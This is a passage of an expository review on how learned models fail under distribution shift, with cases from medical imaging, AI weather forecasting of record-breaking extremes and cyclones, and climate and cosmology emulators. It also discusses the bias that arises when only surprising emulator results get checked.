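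Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In a task to detect breast cancer in tissue samples, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new one. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs, the line accounted for 93%.

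They offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. Two classes of data form round clouds in a space with many dimensions, and the model separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also pushes them apart in a random direction. Then, with high probability,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the function that stretches the scale. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy drops to about 87.5%, and one with 99% drops to about 95%.

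The theory assumes that the random direction is independent of the model. In a space with many dimensions, that direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the one the model uses, so the push hardly affects the model's answers. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. In the galaxy example, the new camera changes exactly the feature that the colour model uses, even without an adversary, so the theory gives no reason to expect the relation to hold there.

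### When the relation reverses

Later work has found conditions under which models that score better on ordinary test data tend to score worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data can cause this when the inputs also contain many nuisance features (features irrelevant to the answer).

A positive overall correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy can hide a negative one within a large part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four collections, and the 71,433 images in the shifted test came from a fifth. The correlation between the models' ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. The team then used an optimization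 program to search for the images on which the correlation was weakest or reversed. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60.

A search for negative correlations might find some by luck, so the team chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The result held even when the two groups contained different types of network, while random subsets still showed a positive correlation. Incorrect labels could also explain the result, because a more accurate model would disagree with a wrong label more often. The team found almost no correlation in either direction on the images most models got wrong, which makes this explanation less likely, but only experts rereading the X-rays could rule it out.

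The size of the hidden subset varies widely. In a test on sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained about 6% of the images. A correlation of −0.60 means that the better models tended to do worse on those X-rays, but it doesn't measure how much worse. Finding the subset also required labels for the new data, which scientists often don't have when they start using a component.

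Researchers also dispute whether the usual benchmarks test for shortcuts at all. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most do not. A shortcut harms a model only if its link with the right answer weakens enough or reverses in the new data, so models that use the shortcut can score well on a benchmark where the link survives. The paper derives conditions under which a benchmark would reveal reliance on shortcuts. Under those conditions, the strong positive relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data should disappear, yet most leading benchmarks still show it. The conference version recommends looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better tests.

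If they are right, we can learn little about shortcuts from Miller's lines. But a defender of the lines can reply that shortcuts may also keep working through most real changes of hospital or camera, so a benchmark isn't faulty just because they keep working in it. The mathematics can't settle this. Somebody would have to collect a representative sample of the changes that scientific instruments and populations go through, and count how many break the links that models rely on.

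### Does training favour the sound solution?

Another reply is that training does not pick from F* at random, so the existence of bad models with equal scores would hardly matter if training strongly favoured sound ones. But training can favour the shortcut instead, and even a choice of units made for convenience can cause this. In the galaxy example, suppose the software records colour on a scale twice as large, as +2 or −2. Each training step adds twice as much to the colour weight, which multiplies a number twice as large. If both weights start at zero, colour ends up contributing four times as much to the total as shape, and training produces a colour model every time.

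Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this kind of simple classifier mathematically and found that training can produce reliance on misleading features even in easy tasks where one would expect it to succeed. Practitioners can sometimes reduce this reliance. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that taking larger steps in training makes models less dependent on shortcuts. But practitioners still need a way to check that this worked for the feature in question, and the ordinary test score doesn't provide one.

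Scientists can get some warning of errors without labels by running several models on the new data and counting how often they disagree. The shape and colour models would disagree on exactly the 10% of galaxies with the wrong colour, which would reveal a problem but not which model is right. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement to estimate accuracy. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of networks tends to follow a similar one, and it can be measured without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting performance on shifted data. On groups not defined by a strong shortcut, a method based on agreement ranked models fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92, but current methods fail on groups that are.

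## Do learned weather models fail on events beyond their training record?

Scientists who apply a learned component to new data often have no correct answers to check it against. Weather forecasters get the correct answers within days, and they can also test a learned model on decades of archived cases and compare it with a well-developed conventional forecasting process. Events outside the archive matter to them because record-breaking heat and storms often do the most damage.

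A *physics-based weather model* lays a grid over the atmosphere and steps the equations of atmospheric motion forward in time, with approximations for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. The usual benchmark is HRES, a high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose grid points are about 9 km apart. Every forecast needs a starting state for the whole atmosphere, but instruments measure only parts of it. ECMWF therefore adjusts a recent short forecast to fit the latest measurements, a procedure called data assimilation. A *reanalysis* applies the same procedure to measurements from past decades, using one version of the model throughout. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis.

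A learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere x at one time and computes the state a few hours later, for example

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. The model's builders set θ by training on pairs of successive ERA5 states, without giving the model the equations of motion. The finished model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a leading physics-based one.

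Either kind of model can produce a single forecast or an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 10 of the 50 forecasts put tomorrow's temperature above 35°C, the forecaster can estimate the probability of that at about 20%.

### A model trained without strong cyclones

A learned model might forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data if it had picked up the physics from weaker ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing the strong storms from the data and retraining. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model from the chip company NVIDIA, and prepared five versions of the ERA5 record for 1979–2015:

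- Full, with nothing removed.
- noTC, without any global snapshot in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) somewhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, and this cut removes roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale. It took out a quarter of the data.
- Rand, a control of the same size and seasonal mix as noTC, from which they removed snapshots at random but kept every strong cyclone.
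- noWP and noNA, without the strong cyclones of the Western Pacific and the North Atlantic respectively.

They trained five copies on each set from different random starting weights, for a total of 25 models. Each took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, defined as storms whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They ran every copy from 51 slightly different starting states for each storm, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

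In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The Full and Rand models forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts predicted pressures below 970 hPa. All 255 noTC forecasts had Lee weakening and then slowly recovering, and none predicted a pressure below 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster relying on the noTC forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

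The other storms followed the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues started the noTC forecasts a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models had some skill for the first day, but the predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near that threshold. When they started the forecasts a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, when it was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the models forecast that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation had become unstable and was about to break down. The Rand models had just as little training data and did about as well as the Full ones, so the smaller training set can't explain the failure.

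The Full, Rand and noTC models did about equally well on everything else: global and tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and the paths of the strong storms. This supports the argument for distrust, because someone who had only the usual scores could not have told which model was trained without strong storms.

Retraining the model did not reveal the error either. All five copies gave the same wrong forecast for Lee from all 51 starting states, because they shared training data that lacked strong storms.

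### What the model could and could not transfer

The noTC data contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the model. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, while storms in the middle latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses. Winds rise steeply as pressure falls in the tropics, but the link is much looser in the middle latitudes, where low pressure often comes with light winds. The model therefore had examples of low pressures but none of the storms that produce them in the tropics.

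Training on strong cyclones in one ocean did help the models forecast them in another. The noWP and noNA models were each trained without one ocean's strong storms, yet they forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm they were tested on there, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as the Full model. Sun and colleagues found these results encouraging and somewhat surprising, because the inputs implicitly contain the location and a model could have tied strong storms to particular places. The Atlantic result is weaker evidence, because Atlantic storms made up only about 9% of the snapshots removed for noTC, and noNA was still trained on nearly all the others.

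In a SIAM News article about the experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report similar transfer between regions in other learned models for extreme rainfall. The 2024 flood in Dubai may be an example. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, predicted that unprecedented rain well. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues suggest that a model may cope with a new event if it resembles past extremes from other regions. So rain that is unprecedented in Dubai may still lie within the training record if similar rain has fallen elsewhere.

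*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim of extrapolation. The researchers built a model that generates rainfall scenarios for southeast Texas and trained it without the 96 storm sequences that had the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. When the model was given the first hours of a typical withheld storm, about a third of its scenarios came within a factor of 1.25 of both the storm's real duration and its peak intensity. But the user also tells this model to produce an extreme storm. A forecaster has to predict whether a storm will be extreme, which the noTC models got wrong.

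Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a physical law. In a cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards nearly balances two outward effects, one from the air's circular motion and one from the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g gravity and f a number that depends on latitude. At 100 km from the centre, with a wind of 50 m/s and f = 0.00005 per second, the right-hand side is 0.025 + 0.0025. Dividing by g gives a slope of 0.0028, so the surface should rise by about 2.8 metres per kilometre.

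ERA5's cyclones obey this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the noTC and Full models broke it. The Full model's forecasts were no more consistent with the balance, even though they predicted the storms' strength far better, so this check can't be used to identify which model will miss a strong storm. Forcing a model to obey the balance might not fix the misses either, and Sun and colleagues think the main cause is the missing training examples. They consider it more promising to simulate extreme storms with physics-based models and add those storms to the training data.

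The experiment covers one older model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to fail similarly because they learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation. The cut to the training data was also severe. The noTC models had to extrapolate from 988 hPa to below 970, whereas working models train on records that include Category 5 storms, so a new record storm would usually lie only a little beyond their data. Zhang and colleagues have measured something close to how quickly skill declines as that distance grows, for temperature and wind.

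### Broken records

Zhang and colleagues examined forecasts that others had already made, without retraining any models, at the places and times where the weather broke a record. They defined a record as the highest or lowest value in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for one grid cell in one calendar month. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can account for many of these because it breaks records in neighbouring cells and at successive times.

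The study compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, by root mean square error, which penalizes large errors heavily. Over all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most forecast ranges, and all three beat it on wind at nearly all ranges. But on record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every range, and its lead was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

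The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, as if there were a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it underestimated large heat and wind exceedances only mildly. The noTC forecasts stalled near 988 hPa in a similar way, but the models here were trained on the whole training record.

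These records are less novel than the cyclones. A record for January may be an ordinary temperature for March in the same cell, or for January in a cell further south. The poor results are more striking because the transfer between oceans suggests that a learned model might handle such records fairly easily. However, the poor results could also have a cause unrelated to novelty.

If forecasts are scored only on extreme days, a model that forecasts a record every day will never miss one, and its false alarms will never count against it. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To guard against it, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, whether or not the weather then did. They also compared how many records the models caught for a given share of false alarms. HRES did better both times. The first check is limited because it includes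 only cases where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, so it leaves out any false alarms that HRES raised alone, but the second check counts them.

### An average against a single run

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) argued that the comparison was unfair. The learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested issue single forecasts, which training pulls towards the middle of the possible outcomes. GraphCast learned to minimize squared error, which leads to the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi learned to minimize absolute error, which leads to the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome.

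Suppose a coastal town's July record is 38°C. Tomorrow there is a 60% chance that a sea breeze holds the temperature to 34°C, and a 40% chance that no breeze comes and it reaches 40°C. The average is

0.6 × 34 + 0.4 × 40 = 36.4°C

A forecast of 36.4°C has an expected squared error of 8.6, compared with 14.4 for 34°C and 21.6 for 40°C. A model trained on squared error that knew these odds perfectly would therefore forecast 36.4°C on every such day. It would never forecast a record, although temperatures break the record on 40% of those days. A model trained on absolute error would never forecast one either, because it would always forecast the median, 34°C. A physical run gives either 34°C or 40°C, so it forecasts a record on about 40% of those days.

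This explains very well why learned single forecasts contain too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast on the records. On every day the record is broken, the average is 3.6 degrees too low. A run that picks one of the two outcomes at random, with the right odds, is correct on 40% of those days and 6 degrees too low on the rest, so its root mean square error is √(0.6 × 36), or about 4.6 degrees. It predicts more records than the average does but has a larger error on record days. This is true for any spread of outcomes, because a random pick adds its own scatter to the error of the average. A random pick need not have a larger error than the median, which in this example is 6 degrees too low on every record day, so HRES's lead over Pangu-Weather and FuXi is easier to explain this way.

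HRES can have a smaller error than GraphCast on records only if it contains information about the weather that GraphCast's forecasts lack or if it leans towards extremes. In the example, a run that gave 40°C on 80% of all days, regardless of the breeze, would have an error of only 2.7 degrees on record days, but it would also raise a false alarm on 80% of the days when the breeze came. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time, whereas a typical member would be above it about half the time. Either explanation would fit that result, and telling them apart requires counting the false alarms.

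### Counting the false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, made that count for 2022. The second author led the study of broken records. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer learned model, Aurora, all starting from the same ECMWF data, at ranges from one to ten days. Converted to counts per 100 records that occurred, their rates are:

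| Model | Heat: caught | Heat: false alarms | Cold: caught | Cold: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES did overforecast heat records, predicting 152 for every 100 that occurred. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so overforecasting can't be the whole reason for its advantage on those. Compared with Aurora, it raised about three extra false alarms for each extra heat record it caught, and about two for each extra cold or wind record. On these figures, a warning service that considers a missed heat record worse than three false alarms would prefer HRES, while one that worries about false alarms leading people to ignore its warnings might choose Aurora.

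The choice of score introduces a similar preference. With a score that counts only the days when a record fell, Biegert and colleagues found HRES generally best, as in the earlier study. With a squared-error score that covers everything above the record threshold, including false alarms, HRES came last at the longer ranges. The first score ignores false alarms, and the second penalizes a forecast one degree above the record with an outcome one degree below it three times as heavily as a forecast one degree below with an outcome one degree above. When they separated how informative the forecasts were from how well their values matched reality, the models were about equally informative, except for Pangu-Weather, which did worse.

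In a companion study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) replaced each single forecast with the range of outcomes that tended to follow similar forecasts. If 40°C often follows a forecast of 36°C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning even though 36°C is below the warning threshold. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time, on every type of 2020 record they examined.

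The result is weaker for a forecaster who has to act before the event. Biegert and colleagues fitted and scored the correction on the same 2020 data, and they describe the result as a model's *potential* accuracy. The method can assign probability only to outcomes in the data used to fit it, so fitting it to the years before 2020 would have given every new record a probability of zero. The learned forecasts seem to contain useful information about coming records, but this method could not have extracted it in time.

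### Heat records in ensembles

Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem of the average by comparing ensembles, which give a spread of possible outcomes. They tested two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since forecasting centres rarely issue the raw output.

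Depending on the forecast range, 39 to 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every physics-based member even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

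Much of that gap comes from a known fault in the raw physics-based ensemble, whose members are too alike near the ground. The statistical correction cut its misses to 9 to 16%, as low as WeatherNext 2's. But the corrected ensemble forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, while WeatherNext 2 forecast nearly the right number. On the Brier score, which compares forecast probabilities with what happened and so penalizes both misses and false alarms, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble by 24% for records three days ahead, WeatherGen by 21% and the corrected ensemble by 14%. The learned ensembles did better on every continent.

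This is strong evidence against the view that learned models must do worse than physics-based ones on record heat. Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to face similar difficulties because they train on the same historical data. If such difficulties exist for heat, they were too small to keep these ensembles from outperforming the physics-based ones. Wessel and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

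The learned ensembles' lead depends partly on which dataset is taken as the true temperature. The figures above use ECMWF's operational analyses, which are the starting states of its daily forecasts. ERA5 is a different reconstruction of the same weather, and the two often differ on where records fell. For 2022, the analyses contain 795,818 record cases and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles had no consistent lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. An earlier learned ensemble, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but came last against the analyses. A learned model reproduces peculiarities of its training data, which improves its score when it is tested against the same data.

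Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with 5,778 weather stations, which give a more independent check. WeatherNext 2 was still ahead on the Brier score for records, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The gap in misses was much narrower, though. Of the station records, 50 to 52% were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based one. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a forecast for a whole grid cell smooths out local hot spots, but for users near these stations, about half of the records would still have been above the best ensemble's entire range.

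### Cyclones in the newer models

The same two learned ensembles have more mixed results on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. It scored each ensemble by how much probability the ensemble placed near a storm's actual position. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and WeatherGen beat it on 78%. In the earlier years, the learned ensembles won less often. GenCast, the research version of WeatherGen, was ahead on 68% of storms, and a successor of FourCastNet was ahead on 58%.

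In 2025, both learned ensembles underestimated peak winds at short and medium ranges, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analyses. Sun and colleagues suggest that the learned models forecast tracks well because a cyclone goes mostly where the large-scale winds carry it, and the training data contain many examples of those winds. A storm's strength depends on what happens near its centre, and the data contain far fewer strong storms.

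However, the weak winds may come from ERA5 rather than from a failure to extrapolate. Cyclones in ERA5 are too weak, and the winds in both learned ensembles stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's sharper analyses. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still forecast peak winds that were too low. The learned ensembles also keep a realistic link between wind and pressure in their storms. The rank correlation between the two is −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for WeatherGen, compared with −0.88 in the analyses. This is a looser test than the wind balance that FourCastNet failed, since it measures only how consistently stronger winds go with lower pressures.

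Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms known to have reached hurricane strength, so their study can't measure how often the models predict a cyclone that never forms. They also cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks more accurately than the learned ones, although TCBench used different models, seasons and scoring.

### What the heat result leaves open

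Wessel and colleagues tested only near-surface temperature, and only in 2022. Temperature varies smoothly from place to place and provides hundreds of thousands of record-breaking cases, so its extremes are the easiest to study and perhaps also the easiest to forecast. The study did not test whether learned models can forecast record-breaking cyclones or rainfall. A few large events shaped the results in some regions. ECMWF has since refined the grid of its ensemble, so the physics-based forecasts used in the comparison are out of date.

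It is also uncertain how many of the record-breaking events were outside the models' training data. All these studies define a record by the years up to 2017 or 2019, but some models trained on later data. Biegert and colleagues note that Aurora's training data included 2018 to 2020, so it had already trained on some weather that broke the older records. They doubt that this changed their conclusions much.

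The learned ensembles in the heat study also relied on physics-based software, because their starting states came from ECMWF's data assimilation. When a heatwave is already building, the starting state contains some of the unusual heat. The study therefore compares how learned and physics-based models continue from a state that a physics-based system helped to produce. Forecasting centres run both kinds of model. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now appearing. These models would face a harder test, because an unprecedented situation could cause errors in the starting state as well.

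In the removed-cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues controlled the training data, so there is no uncertainty about what the models had trained on. Wessel and colleagues recommend more such experiments to find out how far forecasts of extremes rely on similar events in training. To test a learned ensemble on heat this way, researchers would delete the hottest episodes from the record, retrain the ensemble from scratch and test it on the deleted range. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet for their 25 models largely because newer models need much more computing power to train.

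## What goes wrong when a learned model stands in for a simulation?

Learned weather models replace an entire forecast model, but climate scientists more often replace one part and keep the rest. A typical climate model divides the atmosphere into cells about 100 km wide, much larger than a thunderstorm. Conventional models represent storms with a *parametrization*, a set of formulas that uses a cell's average temperature and humidity to estimate how much its storms heat and dry the air. These formulas are among the largest sources of uncertainty in projections of climate change. A simulation with cells under 5 km wide can compute large storms directly, but running it for many decades would take far too much computing time. Scientists therefore run it for a few weeks or years and train an emulator on the results.

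Cosmologists use emulators mainly because they need so many simulation runs. Hogg and Villar say that a current experiment could easily use up all the scientific computing capacity of the United States.

*Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019), a paper on climate emulators, describes the usual steps. Researchers run a reference simulation and store its inputs and outputs. They train an emulator on part of this record and test it on the rest, which is called an *offline* test. Then they replace the old formulas in the climate model with the emulator and run the whole model, which is called a *coupled* or *online* test.

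### Feeding the outputs back in

With an emulator in place, the state x of the atmosphere changes at the rate

dx/dt = g(x) + f(x; θ)

where g stands for the known physics, such as the movement of air, and f for the emulator. In an offline test, every x comes from the reference simulation. In a coupled run, x depends on everything the emulator has produced so far.

Suppose the emulator adds a small error ε at each step, and the coupled model multiplies any existing deviation by k. If k is 0.99, the deviation levels off at 100ε. If k is 1.01 and each step covers 20 minutes, the deviation reaches about 129,000ε after ten days. The offline test measures ε but not k, which depends on the emulator and the rest of the model together.

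In *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (2020), Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest on the same 130 snapshots from a 40-day global simulation with 3 km cells, averaged up to 200 km. On 72 later snapshots, the network explained more of the variation in heating than the forest did at every height, although its global average was further off. They then coupled each one to a model with 200 km cells for a ten-day run. The run with the network crashed after about seven days, while the run with the forest finished.

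The coupled runs started on 5 August 2016, within the period of the training snapshots, so unfamiliar weather at the start is an unlikely cause. Brenowitz and colleagues point to feedback, which can quickly take a coupled model into states unlike any in the training data. Even then, a random forest's heating rates stay within the range of its training examples because it predicts averages of them, while a network's can fall outside that range. Both emulators improved on the conventional parametrization in forecasts of up to five days, so someone who needed only a short forecast might reasonably have preferred the network.

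A companion paper, *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues, 2020), explains an earlier crash as something like a shortcut. Storms carry moisture upwards, so moist air high up goes with heavy rain in the training data. A network can score well offline by treating that moisture as a cause of the rain, when it is probably a result. Removing upper-level temperature and humidity from the inputs stopped the crashes. With the same fix, a network trained on a different simulation still crashed within 2 to 15 days every time.

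The paper also describes a way to estimate something like k without a full run. The method couples a simplified, linear version of the network to basic equations for atmospheric waves and calculates which waves grow. Growing waves that travelled faster than about 5 metres per second were a sign of trouble. With all the inputs, some growing waves travelled at 50 metres per second. After the cut in inputs, the fastest of them travelled at about 1 metre per second.

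An emulator with very high offline scores can still go wrong when it runs inside a climate model. *Emulating Fast Processes in Climate Models* (2022) compared two network designs for emulating cloud formation and found that, in these coupled runs, the simpler design had a cloud bias 20 times worse than the other. The extra cloud pushed the climate model so far from the emulator's training data that the emulator also became less accurate.

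### A warmer planet

An emulator can run stably and still give the wrong answer about climate change. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, tested this on an idealized planet with no land, ice or seasons. They trained a random forest to imitate a conventional storm parametrization, so they knew the right answer in every climate. The control climate had an average surface temperature of 288 K (15°C), and the warm one 295 K (22°C).

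A random forest trained only on the control climate reproduced that climate well, including its extreme rainfall, but did not capture the change to the warm climate. Forests trained on both climates, or on the warm climate alone, did capture it. Training on the warm climate alone was enough because its conditions outside the tropics resemble those in the control climate's tropics, so its data covered most of the control climate. The control climate's data did not cover the warm tropics. The averaging that keeps a forest stable probably also limits it here, since an average of past examples can't exceed the largest of them.

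Climate scientists can run the simulation in a warmer climate and add the output to the emulator's training data, as Sun's team proposed doing with simulated storms for cyclones. But this takes more of the computing time that the emulator was meant to save, and the result depends on how well the simulation represents the warmer climate.

### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Coupled runs have become much more stable since then. In the summer of 2024, about 700 teams competed on Kaggle, a data science website, to build the best emulator of a detailed storm simulation embedded in a climate model. The competition scored entries only offline. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) took six designs, five from the winning teams and one from an earlier network. They trained each design in five ways, with three random seeds for each, and coupled all 90 emulators to the climate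 model. Most ran for four or five simulated years without crashing or drifting badly.

Offline scores did not predict the exceptions. Copies trained from different seeds had almost identical offline scores, yet only one of the three copies of one design crashed in the fourth year, and only one copy of another design crashed in the fifth. D'Amour's team found the same underspecification in other fields, with much less dramatic results.

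Giving the networks extra inputs, such as recent changes in temperature and humidity, improved the offline scores of all six designs. With these inputs, the design that had the best offline scores crashed within ten simulated days. Another design, which had drifted badly without them, had the smallest temperature errors of all. A team that chose its inputs by offline score would not have foreseen either result.

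The six designs also shared many errors. All of them left too little water vapour in the atmosphere, particularly in the tropics, so comparing the emulators with each other would not have revealed this fault. No single emulator beat the best earlier results on every variable, although Lin and colleagues reduced the lowest error on individual variables by 8 to 20%.

These tests were also fairly easy in some respects. The grid cells were about 11.5 degrees wide, or nearly 1,300 km at the equator, and the team compared the runs with the simulation that the networks emulate, not with observations. Sea temperatures followed a fixed present-day cycle, so the 90 runs provide good evidence about stability in today's climate but almost none about a warmer one.

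Work on ICON, a German weather and climate model, is closer to practical use. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) reports a ten-year run with a learned scheme for the formation of cloud droplets, ice and rain. The researchers trained the scheme on simulations with 5 km cells, used it in a model with 80 km cells and compared the results with observations. They describe it as the first complete scheme of its kind to run stably for a decade. They say this stability required repeated coupled testing and built-in physical constraints because good offline scores were not enough. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) tested learned storm schemes, and a confidence-weighted mixture of learned and conventional schemes, in year-long ICON runs. Some schemes clearly beat the conventional one on one measure but did worse on another.

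### Which results get checked

A small error in an emulator is much harder to notice than a crash, because the calculation otherwise runs normally. Hogg and Villar argue that scientists will mostly look for such errors when a result contradicts their expectations.

In one thought experiment, two cosmology teams each need so many simulations that they have to use an emulator. Team A gets the values everyone expected. Team B gets a very surprising result about neutrino masses that conflicts with other measurements. A small emulator error could have produced B's result, and a new analysis with the full simulation could settle the matter at great expense. An error could also have produced A's result by hiding a real surprise, but funders have far less reason to pay to check it. Errors that create surprises are therefore more likely to be found than errors that hide them, which biases the published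 record towards what scientists already believed.

Any large set of computationally demanding simulations is impractical to repeat, but Hogg and Villar argue that this problem is more serious with emulators, for two reasons. The better an emulator works, the larger the gap between the computation needed for the original analysis and the computation needed to check it. The check also matters more, because an emulator does not compute exactly what the simulation does, and small deliberate changes to its input can make it fail.

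Hogg and Villar see no simple way to correct the bias afterwards. Rerunning every analysis with the full simulation would make the emulator unnecessary. Testing the emulator in advance helps, but cosmology has far too many possible starting conditions for any set of tests to cover. A fully explainable emulator would largely solve the problem, but they see no present hope of one.

Despite its bias, checking only the surprising results can remove most of the errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 experiments involve real new physics, and that the emulator gives the wrong verdict in a tenth of all cases. Nine of the 90 ordinary experiments then look surprising, and one of the 10 real discoveries looks ordinary. If scientists rerun only the 18 surprising results, they remove the nine false alarms and miss one discovery. This cuts the errors from ten to one, which is a very good use of the money.

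Now suppose that the emulator never creates a false surprise but makes five of ten real discoveries look ordinary. Scientists rerun the five results that still look surprising and confirm them all. The emulator has then passed every check, although it has hidden half of the discoveries.

### Checking without regard to the result

The bias disappears if the chance of a rerun doesn't depend on the result. Scientists can also remove it by rerunning every surprising result and a random tenth of the ordinary ones, then counting each error among the ordinary ones ten times. On average, this gives the right number of hidden discoveries. In the second example, it takes about 15 full analyses instead of the 100 needed to rerun everything.

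A small sample easily misses rare errors. If scientists reran ten of the 95 ordinary results, they would miss all five hidden discoveries about 57% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to rerun 42, bringing the total bill to nearly half of what the emulator was supposed to save. They would also have to choose the sample at random and commit the money before they knew the results.

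Hogg and Villar's claim that the bias has no fix is therefore too strong for a field with hundreds of similar analyses, where randomly checking only a fraction of them can estimate the number of hidden errors. The claim is much more convincing for their own example, because only a few cosmology experiments are that large. If there are three, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, usually none will be.

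### Pre-training on the standard cosmology

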